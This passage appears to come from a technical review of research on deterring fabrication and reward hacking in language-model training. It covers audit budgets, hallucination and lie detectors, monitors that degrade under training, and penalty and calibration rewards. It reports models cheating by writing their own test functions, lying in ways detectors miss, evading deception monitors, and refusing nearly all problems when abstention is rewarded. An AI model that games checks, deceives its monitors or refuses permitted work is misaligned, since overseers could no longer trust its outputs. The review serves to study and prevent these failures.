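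The correction method helps explain why so few audits were enough. The researchers estimated which change to the model would make accepted errors more likely, then moved the model in the opposite direction. They scaled each correction to be at least as large as the ordinary training step, so auditing fewer answers made the direction less accurate but did not weaken the correction. This scaling works much like giving audited comparisons more weight.

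The task also had one main way of cheating, which was copying hints. Correcting the model when audits caught it copying discouraged copying in general. Fabricated answers vary more, so correcting a model for inventing a clinical trial may do little to stop it from inventing court cases.

In simpler simulations from the same paper, the auditor checked the same fixed set of answers throughout training and gave the results no extra weight to make up for the unchecked answers. Errors remained common when the set was small, and in one simulation they fell close to zero only as the set grew. An overseer who always checks the same kind of claim could have a similar problem, even if they audit a reasonable share of answers overall.

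### Where a small budget has the most effect

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found a case in which randomly auditing a third of the answers failed to deter cheating. They used GRPO to train a model on programming problems. The model could cheat by writing its own test function, which a simple check would then run. The problem's real tests exposed the cheating. At the start of training, the model cheated in about 24% of its answers. The reward was 3.5 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for an ordinary failure and −2.5 for cheating caught by an audit.

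The researchers compared ways of choosing which accepted answers to audit. The table gives the share of cheating answers in the last ten of 40 training steps, over three runs of each audit method.

| Audits | Cheating answers |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A third of accepted answers, chosen individually at random | 46% to 56% |
| A third of accepted answers, in whole groups chosen at random | 36% to 52% |
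| A third of accepted answers, starting with the groups that had the fewest | close to 0% |

The last method also used about half as many audits as the random methods, because the number of accepted answers fell as the cheating disappeared.

It works because of how GRPO scores answers. If the cheap check accepts k of the K answers in a group and gives the others the same lower reward, each accepted answer gets a normalised score of

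√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k))

In a group of 16 answers, an accepted answer scores 3.75 if it is the only one accepted and 0.56 if 12 are accepted. A successful cheat therefore changes the model most when few other answers to the same prompt succeed. Suppose a model asked about the missing trial abstains 15 times and invents a summary once, and the unchecked summary gets a higher reward than an abstention. The invented summary then scores 3.75, the highest score possible in a group of 16, and auditing that one answer is enough to prevent this.

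The random audits failed because they caught too few cheating answers. If audits catch a share s of cheating answers, cheating on a single question earns 3.5 − 6s on average, which is less than the 0.5 for an honest failure only if s is above one half. At a third, cheating still earned about 1.5, so it remained the better choice on problems the model couldn't solve.

Larger penalties did not reliably make up for too few audits. When audits started with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers, Li and colleagues found that auditing 20% of accepted answers kept cheating below 0.3%, while auditing 10% left it above 40%. In one run with 10% audits, they lowered the reward for a caught cheat to −11.5. Cheating fell to about 2% halfway through training but rose to 10% by the end. When they continued the run, cheating reached 45% within ten steps. Even at this penalty, a cheat would earn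 an average reward of about 2 if one in ten were caught.

Scaling up the corrections after GRPO had normalised the scores did work when 10% of answers were audited. In a single run, multiplying the change in the audited groups' scores by 3.1 reduced cheating to 0.04%. A difference in scaling may also explain why random audits succeeded in the digit task but failed here. In the digit task, the total correction stayed the same size as audits became rarer, so each error they exposed had more effect on the model, whereas here the penalty for each caught cheat stayed fixed.

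Rescaling has a drawback here, as it does for weighted comparisons. In a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues audited 28% of accepted answers at random and divided the corrections by the audit probability. Two versions of this method reduced cheating, but the resulting models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained by auditing the groups with the fewest accepted answers. Auditing everything gave about the same accuracy as auditing those groups. The random method is designed to produce the same average update as full auditing, so its lower accuracy must come from the noise in its corrections and the way it spreads the audits. This supports the explanation that rare, severe fines fail because of variance.

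These experiments used real test suites as the auditor and covered only 40 training steps, so they provide little evidence about human fact-checkers or longer runs. The best method, auditing the groups with the fewest accepted answers, also has to start early. In programming runs where a caught cheat earned the same reward as an ordinary failure, cheating spread, and the share of cheating answers in groups with at least 12 accepted answers rose from about half to over 80%. The method then found no more cheating than auditing random groups. The policies trained on the Qwen reward model would probably pose the same problem, because they fabricated answers to nearly every question about a nonexistent item.

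## How reliably fabricated answers are detected

An audit discourages fabrication only if it marks false answers more often than true ones. Suppose an overseer audits a share q of answers and subtracts a fine F from every answer that the audit marks false. Fabricated answers lose qdF on average, where d is the detection rate, and true answers lose qfF, where f is the false alarm rate. The incentive to be truthful is the difference:

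q(d − f)F

A penalty F for answers marked false deters fabrication only if fabricating raises the model's expected penalty by more than the model gains from it. Suppose the gain is 0.5 and the overseer audits 10% of answers. If the audits catch 80% of fabrications but also mark 10% of true answers false, F must exceed about 7.1. The threshold would be 6.25 with no false alarms and 12.5 with a false alarm rate of 40%. If audits mark true and fabricated answers false equally often, no penalty is large enough to deter fabrication.

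### When false alarms make a model too cautious

False alarms also give the model a reason to abstain when it is right. In the earlier calculation for a single question, an answer that the overseer catches loses its reward of 1 as well as the penalty F. Adding false alarms changes the confidence threshold to

t = (d − 1/(q(1 + F))) / (d − f)

Suppose a developer wants a threshold of 75%, audits 10% of answers, catches 80% of the fabrications among them and assumes no false alarms. The formula then gives a penalty of 49. If the audits actually mark 10% of true answers false, the threshold rises to 86%, and the model does better by declining questions it has an 80% chance of getting right. A developer who knew the false alarm rate could restore the 75% threshold by lowering the penalty to about 35. With the same false alarm rate and a penalty of 99, the model gains nothing by answering even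 when it is certain.

The penalty therefore has to stay within a range. 1 + F must be above 1/(qd) to deter answers that are certain to be fabricated, and below 1/(qf) to leave the model any reason to answer. In the example, these limits are 12.5 and 100. The upper limit is always d/f times the lower one, however many answers the overseer audits, so only a more accurate test can increase this ratio.

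### Why a detector needs examples of falsehoods

Human checking is slow and expensive, so developers would like to automate it. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask what a program would have to learn from to detect hallucinations. They adapt a theory of language learning from the 1960s, treating each "language" as the set of statements that are true in one possible world. The detector starts with a list of possible worlds but no indication of which one is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict on whether the model ever hallucinates is correct and stays correct.

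Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true statements can reliably identify fabricated answers only if those statements also make it possible to work out which of a collection of possible worlds is the real one. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible for very few such collections.

The proof has to show that identifying the real world and detecting false statements can each be turned into the other. A program that has identified the real world can compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, a program with a working detector can run it on each candidate world as if that world were a model's output. The true statements eventually rule out any world that lacks one of them, and the detector rules out any world that contains false ones.

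For example, suppose a registry numbers its clinical trials from 1 and either stops at some unknown number or continues forever. A model lists every number as a real trial. The detector is shown only real trials, in any order and with repeats. If it is shown only trials 1 to 50 for long enough, it must eventually flag the model as hallucinating, or it would never be right if the registry stops at 50. Then trial 51 appears. The registry may now stop at 51, so if no new trial follows for long enough, the detector must flag the model again. If the registry continues forever, each new trial may appear only after the detector has wrongly flagged the model, so the detector never settles on the right verdict.

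Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly claim that detection is impossible in their example, where each world consists of the multiples of a different whole number. A detector can eventually identify the real world from the smallest number in the list. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

Labelled false statements make detection possible for every countable collection of worlds. The detector now eventually receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. It checks whether the model would produce any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear in the list. In the registry example, an entry marking trial 51 as fictitious would prove that the model hallucinates.

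In this idealised setting, the detector has unlimited time and computing power, the labels contain no errors, and every statement is plainly true or false. Karbasi and colleagues argue that if detection fails under these conditions, it should be harder still in practice. But their definition also requires the detector to eventually be right about every possible model in every possible world, while a developer may be satisfied with one that is right about most answers.

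The positive result is also limited. The detector in the proof works by finding one of the model's own fabrications in an endless list, not by learning what fabrications look like. It is not known how many labelled falsehoods a practical detector would need, or whether it could handle labelling errors. Karbasi and colleagues present the theorem as support for RLHF, but it supports only feedback from people who know which statements are false, not ratings based on impressions.

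The theorem suggests that an overseer checking citations needs more than a collection of genuine papers to train a detector. The overseer also needs known fabrications, or a database so complete that the overseer can presume a missing paper doesn't exist.

### How accurate current detectors are

A reward model's score does not reliably detect fabrication, because a reward model can score invented details higher than honest uncertainty, as the Qwen reward model did. Human raters working under time limits caught between 30% and 70% of wrong answers in the experiments described earlier. Programs built to find hallucinations can do better, at least when they have the source document.

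Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, compared several detectors on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported parts. They report recall, which is the detection rate d, and precision, the share of flagged answers that really contained a hallucination. If b is the share of all answers that contain one and P is the precision, the false alarm rate is

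f = d · b/(1 − b) · (1 − P)/P

The table applies this formula to their question-answering results, on the assumption that one answer in five contains a hallucination.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Precision | Estimated false alarm rate | d − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 88% | 33% | 46% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before the verdict | 80% | 51% | 19% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on human labels | 74% | 76% | 6% | 0.69 |
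| The same Qwen model after self-play | 78% | 77% | 6% | 0.72 |

GPT-4o caught the most hallucinations when it gave only a verdict, but it would be the weakest deterrent in the table because it flagged many sound answers. To deter fabrication with a 10% audit rate and a gain of 0.5 from fabricating, the fine would have to exceed 11.7 with this detector and 6.9 with the self-play detector. Accuracy also depends on the task, as the self-play detector caught 93% of hallucinations in descriptions of structured data but only 69% in summaries.

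Self-play produces labelled falsehoods without human writers. A generator, built from the same model as the detector, writes unsupported answers to questions about a document. Its reward for an answer is higher the less often the detector catches it, but zero if the detector never catches it. The detector then trains on these answers together with faithful ones.

The labels are reliable only if the fabricated answers are false, so Yang and colleagues added automatic checks to confirm that each one contradicts the document or goes beyond it. Of ten sampled answers they examined by hand, nine were hallucinations. Without the checks, none were hallucinations, because the generator had learned to give faithful answers that the detector correctly passed.

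The generator also has to keep improving. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 detection tasks, two rounds of self-play raised a four-billion-parameter detector's average score from 82.5 to 84.4, close to GPT-5.2's 86.1. With a fixed generator, the second round lowered the score to 73.6.

These detectors check whether a document supports an answer. When a model cites a nonexistent trial from memory, it supplies no document to check, so another system would first have to search for evidence.

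A narrower test can avoid both kinds of error. When a model searches a fixed collection before answering, a program can check its citations against a log of the passages it retrieved. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used such logs to test a reward. They replaced a citation with a real passage that the model had not retrieved, then compared the scores of the original and altered answers. With the most successful of up to eight replacements, the altered answer scored at least as high as the original for 6.7% of 593 questions. A larger penalty for unretrieved citations reduced this to zero, though that result is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to 0.5%.

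Adding more penalties made the reward worse. The share rose to 3.4%, because changing the citation sometimes removed one of the other penalties. One of these penalised any citation missing from the benchmark's list of supporting passages, which is incomplete.

Liu and colleagues then trained one model with the original reward and another with the larger penalty for unretrieved citations. The second model's citation precision was 2.0 percentage points higher, and its rate of unsupported citations was 1.7 points lower. But the penalty applied to only 18 of the 58,368 answers in training, and it had no effect in two of the seven affected groups. If every answer in a group receives the penalty, subtracting the group average cancels it, but there were too few violations for this to explain both cases. With so few penalties and only one run per reward, the improvement may be due to chance. The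 test also can't show whether a retrieved passage supports the claim.

Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims as supported or hallucinated. In validation, the probe's AUC was 0.94, meaning it would rank a random hallucinated claim above a random supported one 94% of the time. On new text the model wrote after further training, the system caught 61% of hallucinated claims, and 88% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated.

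If one claim in five is hallucinated, those figures imply a false alarm rate of about 2%. The system catches fewer hallucinations than the detectors in the table, but its d/f is about 29, compared with 13 for the self-play detector and 2 for GPT-4o's bare verdicts. Developers could therefore use a wider range of penalties with it. The comparison is rough because the probes classified single claims and were scored against Gemini's labels. The other detectors classified whole answers and were scored against human labels.

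Detectors that take little compute can also check every answer. With an audit rate of 100%, a detection rate of 61% and a false alarm rate of 2%, q(d − f) is 0.59. For a person who makes no mistakes but audits one answer in ten, it is 0.1. The detector could therefore deter fabrication with a much smaller fine than the person would need, if it stays accurate as the model changes.

### Training against a lie detector

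Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the effect of using a lie detector to select which comparisons an expert reviews. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. They call a reply deceptive if it directly contradicts the preceding context.

Cundy and Gleave trained the lie detector on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the examples with their true labels, then adjusted how readily it flagged a reply. It caught about 68% of lies at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 91% at 1%, and 99.8% at 25%. Of the three settings, the one with a 1% false alarm rate had the largest gap between detection rate and false alarm rate (d − f), at 0.90.

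Simulated raters labelled the remaining examples. A truthful reply was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, so a policy scored highest by lying without being detected. These values represent a cheap rater who prefers the lie unless the detector sends it to an expert. The researchers trained policies with GRPO or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the fixed pairs of replies without generating new ones. The table gives three of the results.

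| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of the policy's answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO generates new answers during training and reinforces those that earn a high reward, while DPO trains on only one pair of replies to each question.

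The critical-share formula for audited comparisons predicts that, under these rewards, the raters would prefer the truth overall if the detector caught a little over a third of lies, but GRPO needed about twice that. The formula doesn't hold if the reward model can distinguish caught lies from missed ones, and here it probably learned to do so, at least in part. A stronger reward model with access to the true reward values generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, which supports this explanation.

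Deception also depended on β, the weight on the Kullback-Leibler penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception under GRPO fell towards zero as β increased, but at values below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods that don't explore, such as DPO, and a strong penalty (a high β) for moving away from an honest starting model. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector. These conditions may be hard to meet, since they note that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower values of β.

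The experiment only partly resembles fabrication. The truthful answer was always in the context, so the policy never had to admit ignorance. The raters also followed a fixed rule. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which uses a more realistic programming task, reports that training against deception detectors can produce either an honest model or one whose deception the detector misses.

### Probes as a reward for correcting mistakes

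Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for dealing with its own hallucinations. When their detection system flagged a claim, the model had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction, and this score became part of the reward. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could influence those activations only by changing the text that the copy processed.

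The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this reduction, 35 percentage points came from inserting retractions and corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 points came from fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves. The remaining 10 points came from the trained model hallucinating less in ordinary answers, without any prompt to reconsider.

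Those 10 points are the most relevant to deterrence, because the other gains require the probes to keep running when people use the model. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. But it was rewarded for repairing flagged claims rather than avoiding them, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a penalty for each flagged claim.

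Prasad and colleagues estimate that the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes supplying the reward, and would have cost $344,000 if Gemini had checked every repair using web search. The researchers used Gemini's labels both to train the probes and to evaluate the result, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could look like an improvement. They also checked labels by hand.

### Auditing a reward model from the inside

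A reward model's activations may reveal problems that its score hides. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to find answers that earn undeserved rewards and another, the auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's activations. They then froze the auditor and used it during ordinary RLHF. If R is the reward model's score and A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, the policy received

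R · A^γ

where γ sets how strongly suspicion reduces the reward.

After ordinary RLHF, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to users' mistaken objections 67.6% of the time, up from 34.1%. With the auditor, it gave in 36.4% of the time, and its helpfulness was almost the same as after ordinary RLHF. In a programming task, cheating occurred in 56.9% of answers after ordinary RLHF and 18.4% with the auditor. Retraining the reward model on the same undeserving answers worked less well than the auditor, with rates of 43.1% for giving in and 32.3% for cheating.

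Beigi and colleagues did not test hallucinations, and their formula has a weakness as a deterrent. If R is positive, even certain detection only reduces the reward to zero, which is equivalent to a penalty of F = 0. An answer sure to be fabricated is then no better than an abstention only if the auditor catches every fabrication. If R is negative, multiplying it by a small A raises it, so suspicion would increase the reward. Reward models have no natural zero point, so a developer would have to choose one before using the formula.

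### Monitors that lose accuracy during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) includes a task in which a model can increase its reward by fabricating facts. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short biographies of historical figures, and its reward depended on the number of facts, the proportion that were true and the overall writing quality. When trained without a monitor, the model learned to add many facts and became less accurate as a result.

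Penalising the model whenever a probe or a language-model judge flagged a biography initially did not reduce hallucination. Using a more capable judge, lowering the threshold for flagging and making the task easier together reduced the hallucination rate by 86 percentage points compared with training without a monitor. The better judge and the lower threshold were both essential. Lowering the threshold catches more fabrications but also causes more false alarms, so it helps only while the detection rate, d, rises faster than the false-alarm rate, f.

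An improved version of the probe method reduced hallucination by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of the problem answers in its training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to hallucinate. If the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, the penalty needed to offset a gain of 0.5 would rise from about 0.8 to 2, even if the probe checked every answer. Wong and colleagues ran their probes on the model in training, while Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy. That may explain part of the difference in results, but the two experiments also rewarded different behaviour.

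The researchers built artificial monitors for a programming task to study a monitor's accuracy separately from its vulnerability to training. These monitors had the correct verdict on whether each answer involved cheating, but gave the wrong one for a random share of answers. At 70% and 90% accuracy, they worked as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, because no way of writing an answer makes an error more likely.

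False alarms also matter in this task because they reduce the reward for honest attempts. An accepted program earned 3.5, a failed one earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt earns 0.65. An honest attempt earns more than cheating only if the monitor is right more than about 83% of the time.

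Testing judges before training did not show which would perform best. Four judges had similar accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training and let through less cheating. A second judge may not provide an independent check. In runs where training reduced one judge's accuracy by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

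A developer therefore needs to repeat the spot checks of passed answers throughout training, using the model's latest output, while it can still stop the run or replace the monitor. Checking some flagged answers as well would give the false alarm rate.

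## How large the penalty must be, and what limits it

When a checker catches every error, a penalty of F produces a confidence threshold of F/(1 + F), so a developer can set any threshold by choosing F. The model still has to learn which threshold applies. Nothing in a question about a clinical trial indicates whether a wrong answer loses 3 points, 9 points or none.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in the question. Each test question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

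p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For a 75% threshold, the penalty is 3. (The paper gives 2, which is a slip.) At a threshold of zero, mistakes cost nothing and the model should always guess.

A test that announces its scoring this way has an open rubric. Some exams for people already have one. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT and GRE once did, and state the penalty in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues later published their argument about scoring in Nature.

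Stating the penalty matters because no fixed level of caution suits every penalty. Suppose a model is 95% likely to be right on each of 60 questions and 60% likely on each of another 40. With a penalty of 1, it averages 62 by answering everything and 54 by skipping the harder questions. With a penalty of 9, it averages −90 by answering everything and 30 by skipping the harder questions. A model that adjusts to the stated penalty gets the better score both times. If the test doesn't state the penalty, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on which penalty is used.

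Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model's ability to adjust whether it answers to a given confidence threshold. A tester can measure this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers. The model never has to state a probability, which avoids unnatural replies such as "I am 1/365 certain that her birthday is 3 March."

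### The case for open rubrics and the objections to it

The proposal is about tests, but it affects training because developers try to improve their models' test scores. If a test scores each answer 1 or 0, a guess can't lower a model's score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. The review is good evidence that tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much fabrication would fall if the scoring changed.

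Kalai and colleagues would add stated penalties to the main benchmarks, including programming tests such as SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but on most leaderboards a model that always guesses will still outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. They accept that any particular penalty is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally it would match the harm a mistake causes, but that varies with the question, the application and the user. An arbitrary penalty still allows a fair comparison if every model is told the penalty.

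In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues reject the argument that better models will make the problem disappear. They say accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. For example, a model that knew more still could not summarise the missing clinical trial.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, in which case no penalty could eliminate it. They give several proofs. In one, they list all possible models and inputs, then define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first input, the second model about the second, and so on. Another uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program, so any model that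 always replies "yes" or "no" must be wrong infinitely often.

These proofs count every output that differs from the truth as a hallucination. In the first, "I don't know" would count as a hallucination, and in the second, the model can't give that answer. The proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model could still abstain when it doesn't know. Mohsin and colleagues themselves say that refusing to answer an undecidable question reveals incompleteness and is not a hallucination.

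Long answers are a harder case. Kalai and colleagues treat an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they note that counting degrees of error would be natural. Suppose a biography makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The whole biography has only a 60% chance of being error-free, so at a threshold of 75% the model shouldn't give it. The model could give a version with only five of the claims, which has a 77% chance of being error-free. A single penalty for the whole answer therefore encourages shorter answers as well as honest ones.

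The stated penalty also assumes that the scorer catches every mistake. If the scorer catches only some mistakes during training, the penalty used to compute the reward must be larger than t/(1 − t), as the threshold formula showed.

### Training with three rewards

Training experiments have tested simpler versions of the idea with a fixed, unstated penalty. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train two models on factual questions. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other differed only in giving 0 for an abstention, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence.

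They tested the models on four question-answering benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Model | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
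| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every setting, almost entirely by replacing them with abstentions. Correct answers increased only for Llama with documents, where the increase accounts for about 7 points of a 35-point fall in errors. In the other three settings, correct answers fell slightly.

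The models mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. The three-valued reward raised the abstention rate by 37 to 68 percentage points compared with the two-valued reward. If both versions of each model had the same factual knowledge, 12% to 22% of the withheld answers would have been correct, well below the 50% threshold.

The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention. When a group of responses to a question includes at least one correct answer, this reward counts an abstention as a failure, so training makes abstention less likely. When none is correct, every response gets −1, so training doesn't favor admitting ignorance over fabricating an answer. Under the three-valued reward, Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose over training in groups with no correct answer and fell in groups with at least one.

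Other training methods were less successful. R-Tuning samples 256 answers to each training question, relabels the question "I don't know" if none is correct, and trains the model to imitate the labels. Without documents, it reduced Qwen's wrong answers to 11.3%, slightly fewer than with the three-valued reward, but left only 9.8% correct. The RLHF baseline changed the average share of wrong answers by less than five percentage points in either direction.

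The models trained with the three-valued reward still answered too often on MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark, giving more wrong answers than correct ones in all four settings. Without documents, Llama answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly. If each wrong answer cancelled out a correct one, Llama would have scored higher by never answering. A penalty that makes a model suitably cautious on average can therefore leave it too willing to answer difficult questions, because it overestimates its chance of getting them right.

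### Rewards for honest confidence

A model could instead answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide whether that is enough. The reward then has to make an honest statement of confidence the best one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure long used to judge forecasters.

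Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. The expected Brier score, which is a cost, is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states 60% confidence, the average penalty is 0.24. If the model states 90%, the penalty is small when the answer is right but large when it is wrong, and averages 0.33. Stating 30% also gives an average of 0.33. In general, if the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper when stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty.

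The model can also choose which answer to give. If it states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but it doesn't preserve this incentive. It replaces the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right receives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an obviously wrong answer stated with 0% confidence receives 0. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best one was less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that suitably scaled rules with a bounded penalty avoid this problem.

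They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares the result with ordinary training, which rewards correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

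| Version | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training for calibration barely reduced accuracy, and it made the model's confidence more realistic even on other datasets, where ordinary training had made it less realistic. On HotpotQA, the share of wrong answers stayed at about 38%, and calibration training mainly lowered the model's confidence in them.

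A well-calibrated model can also fail to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but its confidence scores would be useless for deciding when to abstain. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the trained model gave the correct one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

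The reward doesn't directly discourage inventing a trial either. An invented summary earns 0 if stated with 0% confidence, the same as an abstention in the three-valued scheme, and −0.81 if stated with 90% confidence. The reward therefore penalizes presenting a fabrication as fact, but a fabrication stated with low confidence could still mislead a user who overlooks the confidence figure.

The benefit also depends on how reliably the checks catch fabrications. A proper scoring rule encourages the model to state the probability that the scorer will mark its answer correct. If the scorer catches only one fabrication in ten and accepts the rest, the model maximises its expected reward, at 0.81, by stating 90% confidence in an invented summary. A developer could avoid part of this problem by scoring confidence only on audited answers. The model would then do best by stating a confidence equal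 to the share of audited fabrications that auditors miss, which is 0% if they recognise every one.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of possibilities is. Its Brier reward omits the separate point for a correct answer, so a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average. That is 0.75 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 1 for an answer certain to be wrong. This is harmless if training affects only the stated uncertainty. If training also affects the choice of answer, a model could gain by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

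### When a small reward for abstaining is too much

Developers can also encourage abstention by rewarding it. With full checking, no penalty and an abstention reward of 0.1, a model that maximised its expected reward would still attempt any problem it was more than 10% confident of solving.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this reward in an extra run of their programming experiment that had no auditor. A program earned 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed, and an abstention earned 0.1. The table compares this run with an otherwise matching one in which abstaining earned nothing.

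| Reward for abstaining | Wrong programs on held-out problems | Abstentions on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | not reported here |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 97.5% |

With the abstention reward, the solver produced a correct program in only 1.5% of samples. On LiveCodeBench, it abstained on all 400 problems.

This is far more abstention than a 10% threshold justifies. When Agarwal and colleagues forced their adaptively trained solver to attempt every held-out problem, about 42% of its programs passed. A solver with similar ability should have attempted many of these problems even when rewarded for abstaining. It was a single run, but Agarwal and colleagues cite several other studies in which a fixed abstention reward led to near-universal refusal.

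The size of the abstention reward matters less than how far it exceeds the reward for a wrong answer. When tests exposed every failure, a margin of 0.1 was enough to produce near-total refusal. The same abstention reward had little effect in the main experiment's default profile, where a wrong program that escaped detection earned as much as abstaining.

### How group normalisation cancels the penalty

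GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards may partly explain why such a small reward can have such a large effect. Che and colleagues observed that this division discards the size of a penalty.

Suppose a model gives eight answers about the missing trial, of which two are caught fabrications that earn −F and six are abstentions that earn 0. The average reward is −F/4. The fabrications are 3F/4 below the average and the abstentions F/4 above it, so the standard deviation is

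√[(2 × (3F/4)² + 6 × (F/4)²) / 8] = (√3/4) · F ≈ 0.433F

Dividing gives −0.75F/0.433F, or −1.73, for each fabrication and 0.25F/0.433F, or +0.58, for each abstention. F cancels, so a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 1,000 have the same effect on the model. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards.

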